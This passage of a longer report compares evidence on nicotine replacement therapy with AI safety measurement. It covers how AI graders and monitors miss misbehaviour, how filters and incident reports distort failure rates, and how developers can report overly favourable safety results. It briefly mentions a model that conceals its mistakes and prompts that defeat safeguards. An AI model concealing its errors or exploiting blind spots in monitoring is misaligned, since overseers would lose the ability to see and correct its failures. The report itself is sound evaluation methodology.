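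Jackson, Kock and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in a smaller study from the same research programme, *Real-world effectiveness of smoking cessation aids*. They recorded smokers' urges to smoke at a first interview, then phoned them 12 months later to ask whether they had tried to quit in the meantime. Over-the-counter NRT looked worse in this study, whereas it should have looked better if the timing of the question had been hiding a benefit. The odds ratio was 0.57 with adjustment for other aids, 0.67 with adjustment for personal factors, and 0.71 with both (interval 0.47 to 1.08). An earlier study with the same kind of design and a six-month follow-up found an odds ratio of 0.68.

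The 2022 study reached only 15.6% of the smokers it was meant to follow, and only 168 of the 1,045 people in the analysis had bought NRT. It still found a clear benefit for varenicline, which only 54 people had used, so it could detect a strong effect.

An odds ratio of about 0.7 would mean that buying nicotine gum makes people less likely to quit. This could happen if, for example, buyers would otherwise have used something better. But after more than a hundred placebo-controlled trials, it seems more likely that the buyers still differed from other smokers in some way the researchers hadn't measured. If so, the same difference could be present in the larger survey, and the survey's odds ratio of 1.03 could hide a modest benefit. The difference would need to have a strong effect on quitting to hide the whole benefit found in trials.

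### Forgotten failures

Recall bias arises because people remember and report some past events more often than others. Someone who has quit smoking is unlikely to forget how they did it, but a two-day attempt from months ago is easy to forget, particularly if it was made without medication.

Suppose that 1,000 smokers try to quit unaided and another 1,000 try with NRT, and that NRT doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. All the successful quitters remember their attempts. Of those who fail, half of the unaided group forget the attempt, but only a tenth of the NRT group do.

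| | Unaided | With NRT |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes, all remembered | 50 | 100 |
| Failures | 950 | 900 |
| Failures remembered | 475 | 810 |
| True success rate | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Success rate in the survey | 50 / 525 = 9.5% | 100 / 910 = 11.0% |

The risk ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.15, even though every respondent answered honestly. Both success rates in the survey are too high, but the unaided rate is inflated far more.

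If people remember all their successes, the survey's odds ratio equals the true one multiplied by the share of unaided failures remembered and divided by the share of aided failures remembered. In the example, this is 2.11 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 1.17.

Ron Borland and colleagues found that smokers recalled failed attempts better if they had used medication than if they had tried alone. They argued in 2012 that this bias makes cross-sectional surveys underestimate how well stop-smoking medicines work. In *Estimated Failure to Report Unsuccessful Quit Attempts by Type of Cessation Aid* (2022), Perski, West and Brown tested for such differences among 5,892 people in the English survey who had tried to stop within the past year and were smoking again.

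Their method starts from very recent attempts, which people should remember well. In the week before the interview, 58 respondents had begun an unaided attempt that failed within one to seven days. If people try to quit at a steady rate, that implies about 232 such attempts a month. But respondents reported only 116 that had begun between six and twelve months earlier, or about 19 a month. By this estimate, respondents failed to report 92% of the older attempts.

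The figure is probably too high. The survey asked only about each person's most recent attempt, so a smoker who tried in the spring and again in the autumn would report only the autumn attempt, even if they remembered both. Perski and colleagues doubted some of their own results, such as their estimate that 76% of older unaided attempts lasting two to three months went unreported. An earlier study using the same method had estimated 8.5%.

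In a comparison between aids, the total share of missing attempts matters less than whether that share differs between aids. Among short attempts that had begun more than six months earlier, the missing share was 92% for unaided attempts and 90% for over-the-counter NRT, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.805). The share for prescription NRT, 83%, was also not statistically significantly different from that for unaided attempts, but the share for face-to-face support, 75%, was.

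People reported 8% of their failed unaided attempts and 10% of their failed attempts with over-the-counter NRT. Even this two-point difference has some effect, because the bias depends on the ratio of the two percentages, which is 0.8. Forgetting on that scale would reduce a true odds ratio of 1.76 to 1.41. The recall ratio would have to be below 0.6 to reduce it to the 1.03 found in the large English survey. The 0.8 comes from attempts that people forget especially often, so the average effect should be smaller. Recall bias alone therefore probably doesn't explain why over-the-counter NRT looks ineffective in England, although these estimates are based on small numbers.

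The problem is worse for counselling. If people remember 8% of unaided failures and 25% of failures with face-to-face support, the factor is about 0.3. For these older, short attempts, support that doubled the odds of quitting would then appear to reduce them.

Asking only about recent attempts should help. NAQC's *Effectiveness of Stop-Smoking Medications* (2012) describes a study by Kasza and colleagues that, for this reason, looked at attempts made within a month of the interview. But people can forget many attempts within a month. Perski and colleagues estimate that after 8 to 30 days, people fail to report 38% of unaided attempts that lasted one to seven days and 65% of those that lasted less than a day.

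### Following smokers forward

A prospective study recruits smokers before the outcome and questions them again later, so it relies less on their memory. The best-known one in this dispute is West and Zhou's (2007) *Is nicotine replacement therapy for smoking cessation effective in the “real world”?* It followed smokers in several countries and found that those who used NRT had 2.2 times the odds of quitting (95% interval 1.3 to 3.9).

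The smokers came from an internet panel called the ATTEMPT cohort. According to *The ATTEMPT cohort*, they broadly resembled the smokers in national surveys, except that they were better educated and, in the United States and Canada, more often obese. After a year, 52% were still responding. People with different characteristics dropped out at similar rates, which is reassuring, but those who had gone back to smoking may still have been less willing to reply than those who had quit.

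In an editorial in the same issue of the journal, Shiffman (2007), in *Nicotine replacement therapy for smoking cessation in the “real world”*, wrote that the result refuted the doubts raised by retrospective studies, and noted that it closely matched the trials. (Shiffman was an exclusive consultant to GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business and had a financial interest in a new nicotine medicine.)

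"Refuted" is too strong, because following people forward reduces forgetting but still leaves them to choose their own treatment. People who pay for NRT may be more committed, which would exaggerate its benefit, and also more addicted, which would hide it. The English follow-up studies, one of which Robert West co-authored, were prospective too, and their odds ratios were about 0.7. Those figures are for over-the-counter NRT alone, which might explain part of the difference, but the results should not be this far apart if a prospective design were enough to settle the matter.

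One way to judge a survey is to check whether it detects treatments that work in trials, and the results are mixed. The large English survey found clear benefits for varenicline and e-cigarettes. It found none for telephone counselling (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.58 to 1.50) or bupropion, both of which have raised quit rates in trials, although few respondents had used either. The odds ratio for written self-help materials was 0.73, which also conflicts with trials. In the Massachusetts study of people who had recently quit, as George noted, former light smokers relapsed least if they had used neither NRT nor counselling. If this were a causal effect, it would mean that counselling makes light smokers more likely to relapse. The national American surveys that matched users with non-users also found no benefit from varenicline. When a method misses several treatments that work, its failure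 to find a benefit from NRT is weaker evidence against NRT.

Another approach compares whole populations before and after NRT became easier to get, so it no longer matters who chose to use it. *Over-The-Counter Nicotine Replacement Therapy* (Amodei and Lamb, 2008) reports that quitting increased only minimally after NRT went on sale without a prescription in the United States. But a large increase was always unlikely. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed and a fifth of people who try to quit start using NRT. With a risk ratio of 1.55, the overall success rate rises from 10% to 11.1%, and a tax increase or a new smoking ban could easily produce or cancel a change of that size.

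Hughes, Peters and Naud reviewed both kinds of study in 2011. According to NAQC's summary in *Effectiveness of Over-the-Counter Nicotine Replacement Therapy* (2011), most studies found more quitting among NRT users, but only about half found a statistically significant difference, and the most rigorous found no advantage. The reviewers concluded that more analyses of this kind were unlikely to settle the question. Fifteen years later that looks about right, because the English data have made the estimates much more precise but have not removed the doubt about whether people who choose NRT differ from those who don't.

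### How the same errors affect AI

Users choose AI models much as smokers choose treatments. A company worried about misuse may pick the model with the strongest safeguards, and someone who wants help with a crime may look for the one with the weakest. Developers can introduce a similar bias by sending risky conversations to a more cautious version, just as a doctor gives the strongest drug to the sickest patients.

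Suppose a standard model misbehaves in 10% of risky conversations and 0.1% of ordinary ones, and a guarded version halves both rates. The developer sends more of the risky conversations to the guarded version, so they make up half of its traffic but only 1% of the standard model's. The guarded version then misbehaves in about 2.5% of its conversations and the standard one in 0.2%. The safeguard appears to increase misbehavior more than tenfold, even though it halves the rate in both kinds of conversation.

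The developer can correct for this by comparing risky conversations only with other risky ones, if it can identify them, much as a smoking study can adjust for cigarettes smoked per day. But a user's intentions, like a smoker's determination to quit, may be hard to detect in the data.

Forgetting is less of a problem if the developer keeps logs, but the logs still have to be checked for misbehaviour. With millions of conversations, the grader is usually automated, and often another AI model. Suppose it catches 90% of real misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If the true misbehaviour rate is p, the share it flags is 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p).

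- At a true rate of 0.01%, the grader flags 1.01% of conversations.
- At a true rate of 0.1%, it flags 1.09%.

Misbehaviour has become ten times as common, but the measured rate has barely changed. The same grader can also create a gap where none exists. If people check every flag in the pre-deployment evaluation but none after release, a model with an unchanged true rate of 0.1% will score 0.09% in the test and 1.09% in use.

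In principle the developer can subtract the false alarms, but it would need to know their rate very accurately. If 1.09% of conversations are flagged, assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.95% gives an estimated misbehaviour rate of about 0.16%, while assuming 1.05% gives about 0.04%. It is better to have people check a random sample of the flagged conversations. They also need to check a sample of unflagged ones to find out what the grader misses.

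Real-world data may leave out some conversations, such as those a filter blocks. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests in testing. After release, a filter blocks 900 of every 1,000 such requests, mostly the crude ones, and the model gives harmful answers to 30 of the 100 that get through. The model's rate on the requests that reached it is 30%, three times the test result. The rate for the whole product, counting every dangerous request users sent, is 3%, less than a third of the test result. A report that doesn't state which requests it counted could therefore make harmful answers seem either more or less common than in testing.

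Logs may also lack conversations that customers do not allow the developer to keep. If those customers give the model the widest permissions, the logged misbehaviour rate may be too low. Deployment simulation misses these conversations too, because it starts from recorded ones.

Among sources of real-world AI data, incident reports are the most like smokers' memories of trying to quit. Smokers tend to forget their failed attempts, whereas incident reports contain only failures and omit the millions of uneventful conversations. Smokers also know whether they are smoking, but someone who receives subtly wrong legal advice may never find out. Incident reports therefore favour failures that are easy to see, and a model that conceals its mistakes will generate fewer reports.

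Reporting habits also change. Suppose an older model caused 1,000 failures in a year and users reported 2% of them, or 20. Its successor causes only 500, but it is famous and journalists are watching, so people report 10%, or 50. The number of reports more than doubles even though failures have halved. A new legal duty to report incidents could have the same effect. But users who get used to a model's faults may stop reporting them, so reports can fall even if the model hasn't improved.

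### What random assignment would add

When researchers planned the Canadian trial of mailed patches, a systematic review had already covered 132 randomised trials of NRT. But according to the trial's protocol, *Randomized controlled trial of mailed Nicotine Replacement Therapy to Canadian smokers*, no randomised trial had tested whether giving out free NRT on a mass scale would raise the quit rate. An AI developer may similarly have many tests of a safeguard but no randomised comparison among its own users.

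Such a comparison is much easier to set up for software than for nicotine patches. The developer can randomly assign users to a version with or without the safeguard, which balances the two groups even in intentions that nobody can measure.

Random assignment also makes a poor grader more useful. If the grader makes the same errors on both versions, its false alarms largely cancel when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. In the earlier example, the flagged shares of 1.09% and 1.01% differ by 0.08 percentage points, close to the true difference of 0.09. The ratio between them is still far off, at about 1.08 instead of 10. Reliably detecting such a small difference would take roughly 250,000 conversations in each group, and more if a few heavy users account for many of them. A sample that large would be impossible for most drug trials but is feasible for a popular chatbot.

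The developer could then compare the safeguard's effect among real users with its effect in pre-deployment tests. The difference would be an efficacy-effectiveness gap in the same sense as the one for nicotine replacement. A higher misbehaviour rate after release than before is much harder to interpret, because the users, the filters and the grader may all have changed at once.

Random assignment doesn't correct for a grader that treats the two versions differently. If the safeguard teaches a model to phrase harmful answers more politely, and the grader responds mainly to tone, the experiment will show an improvement that isn't there. Users can also undo the assignment. Someone refused by one version may open a second account or try a competitor's model, much as callers to the English quitline who got no free patches found NRT elsewhere. And if a developer suspects that a model without the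 safeguard could help someone build a weapon, it can't reasonably give half its users that version as a test.

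## Relative effects, absolute rates and rare failures

Whether there is a gap between results in a trial and results in ordinary use can depend on how the effect is expressed, even when the data from both are good.

Suppose NRT doubles the chance of quitting. In a trial where 10% of smokers quit on placebo, 20% would quit on NRT, a gain of 10 percentage points. Among people who try to quit by themselves, perhaps 3.5% succeed unaided, so the same doubling would raise the quit rate to 7%, a gain of 3.5 points. The risk ratio is 2 in both settings, so there is no gap on that scale, but the gain in percentage points is about two-thirds smaller outside the trial.

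### Which number stays the same

To predict a treatment's effect in a new setting, we have to choose which measure of the effect to hold constant. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of blood-pressure drugs that cut the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 times its untreated level. For people with a 20% risk, the drugs reduce it by 8 percentage points, and doctors need to treat 13 people to prevent one stroke. For people with a 1.5% risk, the drugs reduce it by 0.6 points, and doctors need to treat 167. The reduction could not be 8 points in both groups, because the second group's risk is only 1.5% without treatment.

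Counting failures instead of successes gives yet another prediction. In the nicotine example, the trial's failure rate falls from 90% to 80%, so NRT prevents one in nine failures. If it prevented the same share of failures among people quitting by themselves, 14.2% of them would succeed. The long-term quit rate in studies of over-the-counter NRT is about 7%, which is closer to the prediction from doubling the success rate.

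Colnet and colleagues show that, in theory, the difference in points is the easiest measure to carry over, because researchers need to adjust only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect, not for everything that affects the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, this works only at some baseline risks. In practice, ratios seem to carry over better. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses and estimated the share of variation between studies that went beyond chance. In about 40% of them, that share was more than one percentage point higher for differences than for ratios, and in 10% to 15% it was more than one point lower. The paper offers this only as supporting evidence, since the estimates are unreliable when a meta-analysis has few studies. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among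 studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Turner and Higgins, 2015) had found the same pattern, but in an earlier version of the same database.

For AI, the choice between relative and absolute effects depends on what the developer has changed. A filter that blocks half of all harmful answers, whatever their source, has a risk ratio of 0.5 in both testing and ordinary use. But suppose a new tool causes a new kind of failure in one of every 1,000 conversations. In a test with difficult prompts, the failure rate might rise from 1% to 1.1%, which looks minor. In ordinary use, it might rise from 0.01% to 0.11%, eleven times the original rate.

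### From one attempt to a whole population

Amodei and Lamb use a simple formula to show why selling NRT over the counter could barely change the national quit rate, even if the product kept its full effect:

impact = share of smokers who try to quit × share of attempts that use NRT × success rate of those attempts

They assume that 40% of smokers try in a given year, that 20% of attempts involve NRT, and that 7% of those succeed. The result is 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.07 = 0.0056, so 0.56% of smokers quit with NRT each year. (Only half of them quit because of it, if 3.5% would have succeeded anyway.)

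Amodei and Lamb then ask what would happen if NRT use had doubled when it went on sale over the counter.

| | NRT in 10% of attempts | NRT in 20% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who quit with NRT | 0.28% | 0.56% |
| Smokers who quit without it | 1.26% | 1.12% |
| Total | 1.54% | 1.68% |

The total rises by only 0.14 percentage points. In a survey of 10,000 smokers, that means 168 quitters instead of 154, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. Researchers would need about 127,000 smokers in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The largest of the three California surveys had fewer than 10,000.

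A small fall in the number of attempts would also hide the gain. If 36.7% of smokers tried to quit instead of 40%, the total quit rate would be back at 1.54%. The share of American daily smokers who had stopped for at least a day in the past year did fall, from 45.8% in 1995 to 40.7% in 1997, although these figures leave out people who had quit successfully. The share of American adults who smoked was 24.7% in both years, but this is weak evidence against over-the-counter NRT, because an extra 0.14% of smokers quitting would have lowered that share by only about 0.03 percentage points in a year.

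Wider use of NRT would also have a limited effect. By Amodei and Lamb's figures, 2.8% of smokers would quit each year if every attempt involved NRT, and 4.2% would quit if every smoker tried, with NRT use unchanged.

The same multiplication applies to AI. The number of harmful answers depends on how many conversations people have, how often a risky situation comes up, and how often the model then fails. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but people use it three times as much, it gives 50% more harmful answers. The developer can truthfully say that the model is safer even though total harm has increased.

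### Comparing two groups and measuring one rate

A nicotine trial compares quit rates in two groups, whereas most AI safety evaluations report the misbehaviour rate of one model, with no control group. The comparison is less sensitive than a single rate to how a study defines its outcome or treats its participants. A lenient definition of quitting raises the quit rate in both groups, as counselling did in the Cochrane trials. Much of that increase cancels when researchers divide one rate by the other, but an evaluation with no control group has no second rate to divide by.

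OpenAI's data show how far apart the rates can be. The company tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", which it picks from real conversations because earlier models misbehaved in them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets the results beside the rates in ChatGPT after release. These are the figures for GPT-5.2 and its successor, GPT-5.4:

| Disallowed content | Test: GPT-5.2 | Test: GPT-5.4 | In use, per 100,000 responses: GPT-5.2 | In use, per 100,000 responses: GPT-5.4 |
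|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% | 21.0% | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% | 5.7% | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Graphic violence | 9.1% | 16.9% | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.1% | 2.9% | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8 | 4.6 |

For GPT-5.4, harassment was about 330 times as common in the test as in use, and graphic violence more than 1,200 times as common, so no single factor converts test rates into rates in use. But the relative change between the models was sometimes very similar in both settings. Harassment, for example, rose by 11% in the test and 13% in use.

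Challenging Prompts did not always give the right direction of change. Help with violent crime became more common in the test but less common in use. Extremist content never appeared in the test for either model, although it became more than five times as common in use. Across three model updates, a rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts gave the right direction in seven of them. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the testers had no failures to compare.

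A test comparing two models also predicts how they compare in use if the new model changes the failure rate by about the same factor in every kind of conversation, because the ratio then doesn't depend on the mix of conversations. Suppose instead that the old model fails in 10% of deliberate attacks and 0.01% of ordinary conversations, while the new one fails in 5% and 0.02%. The new model fails half as often in a test made up of attacks, but if only one real conversation in 10,000 is an attack, it fails nearly twice as often in use.

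Comparisons also take more testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what developers can conclude from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. If a model fails on 1% of prompts and its successor on 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. To show that one model's rate is below 1%, a run of 299 prompts without a failure is enough. (Kaur treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. Giving both models the same prompts should reduce the number somewhat.)

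### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 tests, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so seeing no failures puts a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody had during a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance also applies it to side effects first reported after a drug goes on sale, which can make them look more common than they are.

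By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The volume has probably grown since, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) suggests. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.3%. At 2.5 billion messages, 0.3% would mean 7.5 million failures a day. That upper limit applies only if the tests resemble ordinary messages. If all 1,000 were requests for dangerous help, and one message in 10,000 is such a request, the limit is 750 failures a day on those requests.

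Many published tests are about this size or smaller. Kaur examined eight widely used sets, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. The smallest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and the largest is a multiple-choice exam, but developers use all eight to support similar claims about safety. The table gives the chance that a model will pass with no failures, depending on its true failure rate.

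| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur does not conclude that these tests are worthless. If a developer wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a test of 520 prompts with no failures is strong evidence for the lower rate, because that result is about 14 times as likely at 0.5%. A single failure would still favour the lower rate, since a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times. But if the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the developer learns almost nothing from a test with no failures, because that result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

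OpenAI's deployment simulations are far larger than these test sets, but they still miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. The developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. At a rate of one failure per 10 million messages, ChatGPT's users in mid-2025 would have encountered it about 250 times a day.

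An audit also has to detect the failures that occur in its sample. When OpenAI's researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, finding nothing ruled out only failures more common than about 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000.

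### When tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that the tests are drawn independently from the conversations the result is supposed to describe. Asking a model the same question 1,000 times gives a good estimate of how it responds to that question, but little information about how it responds to others.

Real test sets have a milder form of this problem, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts then provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

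Developers don't always publish enough to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts, sampling five responses to each, and reported four cases in which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt of between 0.3% and 3.1%. A user's risk depends on the failure rate per response, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful.

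Trials in expert red teaming are easy to miscount in the same way. A tester who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. An independent repeat needs a different person or at least a fresh approach. Failures can also come in bursts after release. If a prompt that defeats the safeguards spreads online, failures may rise from none in one week's sample to dozens in the next.

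### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling becomes impractical for probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Researchers are therefore looking for shortcuts.

One way to estimate the rate of a rare failure is to make it more common and then correct for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more often. It then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model, so an answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5% chance of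 containing even one such failure. The estimate is for a given prompt, however, and does not account for how often users will send that prompt or one like it.

Some prompts are much more likely than others to trigger a failure, and the highest failure probability in a sample of prompts rises predictably as the sample grows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extended that trend to forecast failures among up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

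These methods are promising but immature. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a recent comparison of ways to generate realistic examples of a model's unwanted behaviour, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by ordinary sampling and training the model on them. When the behaviour is very rare, finding those examples takes a lot of sampling.

Kaur proposes using better tests instead of more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. To measure the team's 90% success rate, a developer would have to try the team on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur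 found that almost no developers report doing so.

### Severity

Researchers can add up quitters because one person giving up smoking counts about as much as another, but AI failures differ too much in severity to be added together. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, needless requests for confirmation fell from 45.0 to 17.6 per 100,000 responses, while extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6. A combined rate for the two would have fallen by about half, even though most people would consider the change for the worse.

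Severity also affects how much evidence a developer needs. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that before testing the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Kaur shows that the developer should release it only if the test results are at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on half that, 915 prompts without a failure are enough. If the unsafe model fails on 0.01% and the safe one again on half that, the developer needs about 92,000.

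The most severe failures may be even rarer. Where that is likely, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging their test sets and state what other evidence they rely on. Some of that evidence could come from a test of dangerous ability in which experts try and fail to get the model to design a working weapon.

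## Who pays for the test and which results are published

A good test result means less if the people who published it withheld bad ones. Companies that sell nicotine gum and patches paid for many of the trials of those products, and AI developers usually run the safety tests on their own models. Both have a reason to prefer good results and some control over which results other people see.

### Sponsored trials of gum and patches

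Etter, Burri and Stapleton (2007), in *The impact of pharmaceutical company funding on results of randomized trials*, sorted the trials in the Cochrane review of NRT by who had supported them. They left out the newer products because too few of their trials lacked industry support, which left 52 trials of gum and 38 of patches, with 34,473 participants in total.

| | Industry support | No sign of industry support |
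|---|---|---|
| Trials | 49 | 41 |
| Patch trials | 31 (63%) | 7 (17%) |
| Average number of participants | 479 | 268 |
| Trials with a statistically significant result | 25 (51%) | 9 (22%) |
| Pooled odds ratio (95% interval) | 1.90 (1.67 to 2.16) | 1.61 (1.43 to 1.80) |

Trial size may explain part of the large difference in significant results, because larger trials reach significance more often even when the product works equally well. If NRT raises the quit rate from 10% to 15%, a trial with 479 participants has about a 38% chance of a significant result, and one with 268 has about a 24% chance. But size can't explain all of it, since Etter, Burri and Stapleton report that trial characteristics did not account for the difference.

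The pooled odds ratios are a fairer comparison because a larger trial makes the estimate more precise without making it higher. The pooled odds ratio for industry-supported trials is 1.18 times that for the other trials. If industry support had no effect on the results, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.058), which is just above the usual 5% threshold.

Etter, Burri and Stapleton then looked for missing trials with a funnel plot, which plots each trial's result against its precision. Large trials should cluster near the true effect, while small trials should scatter widely but about equally on both sides of it, forming a symmetrical funnel. If companies leave small trials with disappointing results unpublished, one side of the funnel's wide end will have fewer points. The industry trials showed this asymmetry (p < 0.001) and the others did not.

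Researchers can estimate how the missing trials would have changed the average. One common method, trim and fill, adds a mirror image of each small, favourable trial that has no counterpart on the other side of the average, then pools the results again. The imputation by Etter, Burri and Stapleton lowered the odds ratio for industry trials from 1.90 to 1.64 (interval 1.43 to 1.89), almost the same as the 1.61 for other trials. The odds ratio for all 90 trials fell from 1.73 to 1.62. Even after this correction, about five more people in every 100 had quit at one year because of NRT.

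### Why the sponsored results were better

Unpublished trials are a good explanation, because the asymmetry appeared only where a company had an interest and the correction removed nearly all of the difference. But nobody has seen the missing trials, and small trials can also have better results for legitimate reasons, such as more attentive staff. In that case, the imputation would add failures that never happened and remove a real benefit. Evidence from other meta-analyses is also less clear. *Efficacy of pharmacotherapies for short-term smoking abstinence*, which pooled results from 101 NRT trials at about four weeks after the quit date, found only marginal evidence of publication bias.

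Etter, Burri and Stapleton also suggest that researchers in better-funded trials may have persuaded more participants to keep using the gum or patches, which would make the product work better. They had no data on how much money each trial received, so they could not check this.

The trials may also have other real differences. For example, most of the patch trials had industry support, and the patch did a little better than gum in the Cochrane review. Adjusting for basic characteristics should account for the type of product, but a company may also choose doses, clinics or participants that suit its product in ways a reviewer can't easily record.

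These explanations have different consequences for people who buy NRT in a shop. If companies hid disappointing trials, the published benefit was always too high, and customers lose nothing by using NRT without supervision. If well-paid staff kept participants on the treatment, the benefit in the trials was real, but customers may miss part of it.

Disappointing trials may get little attention even when they are published. Etter and Stapleton (2009), in *Citations to trials of nicotine replacement therapy were biased toward positive results*, found that, among 105 trials, those with significant results had a median of 41 citations, compared with 17 for the rest. Industry-funded trials had a median of 28, compared with 16.5 for the others. A systematic review includes a trial whether or not anyone has cited it, but a doctor who reads only the most famous papers will think the treatment works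 better than it does.

### How much of the nicotine gap sponsorship could explain

The large English survey discussed earlier found an adjusted odds ratio of 1.03 for over-the-counter NRT, compared with 1.90 in industry trials and 1.61 in other trials. Sponsorship could explain about a quarter of the fall from 1.90 to 1.03. This share is calculated with natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences that add up. The total fall is 0.61 on the log scale, and the difference between industry trials and other trials is 0.17.

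That share is very uncertain. Given the confidence intervals of the two pooled odds ratios, industry figures could be anywhere from no different to about 1.4 times as high, so the share could be anywhere from zero to just over half. It also depends on the starting point. Most people would start from the figure for all the trials together, 1.73, which already includes many trials without industry support. Correcting that figure to 1.62 accounts for only about an eighth of the fall from 1.73 to 1.03.

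The calculation is only an illustration, because the trials and the survey did not measure the same thing. The trials assigned NRT at random and followed smokers for at least six months, whereas the people in the survey had chosen it themselves and might have tried to quit only a few weeks before the interview. If confounding made the survey's estimate of 1.03 too low, the total fall is smaller, and sponsorship could explain a larger share of it.

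### How a developer can get too good a result

An AI developer often chooses the tests for its own model, runs them, grades the answers and writes the report. At several points, the result can become too favourable even if the developer invents no data and doesn't mean to mislead anyone. Most of the documented cases concern capability benchmarks, where a high score helps sell the model, but safety testing involves the same choices.

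Developers first choose what to test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes that they publish the benchmarks that show their models' strengths. When a score is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld the result. Safety reporting has similar gaps. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators for tests relevant to child sexual abuse material. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety, and several widely used products, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no card at all. This audit measures only disclosure, because the companies may have tested for the problem without reporting it.

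A developer that pays for a benchmark may also see the questions in advance. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that OpenAI's promise not to train the model on the problems was only verbal.

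Published scores can also depend on how many attempts a developer makes. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with many plausible wordings of the instructions. Most models' published scores were higher than their median scores across those wordings. The paper calls this "prompt hacking", but notes that it can happen innocently when a developer reports whichever prompt worked best during development.

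A developer testing a model for a dangerous ability gets the more convenient result by trying less hard. Suppose a model completes a step in making a weapon in 2% of attempts. One attempt will probably fail, but 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. A report that the model "could not complete the task" therefore means very little unless it gives the number of attempts.

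Developers can also choose which version of a model to test. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation and entered it on the LM Arena leaderboard, but released a substantially different version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks, as *The Benchmark Trap* reports.

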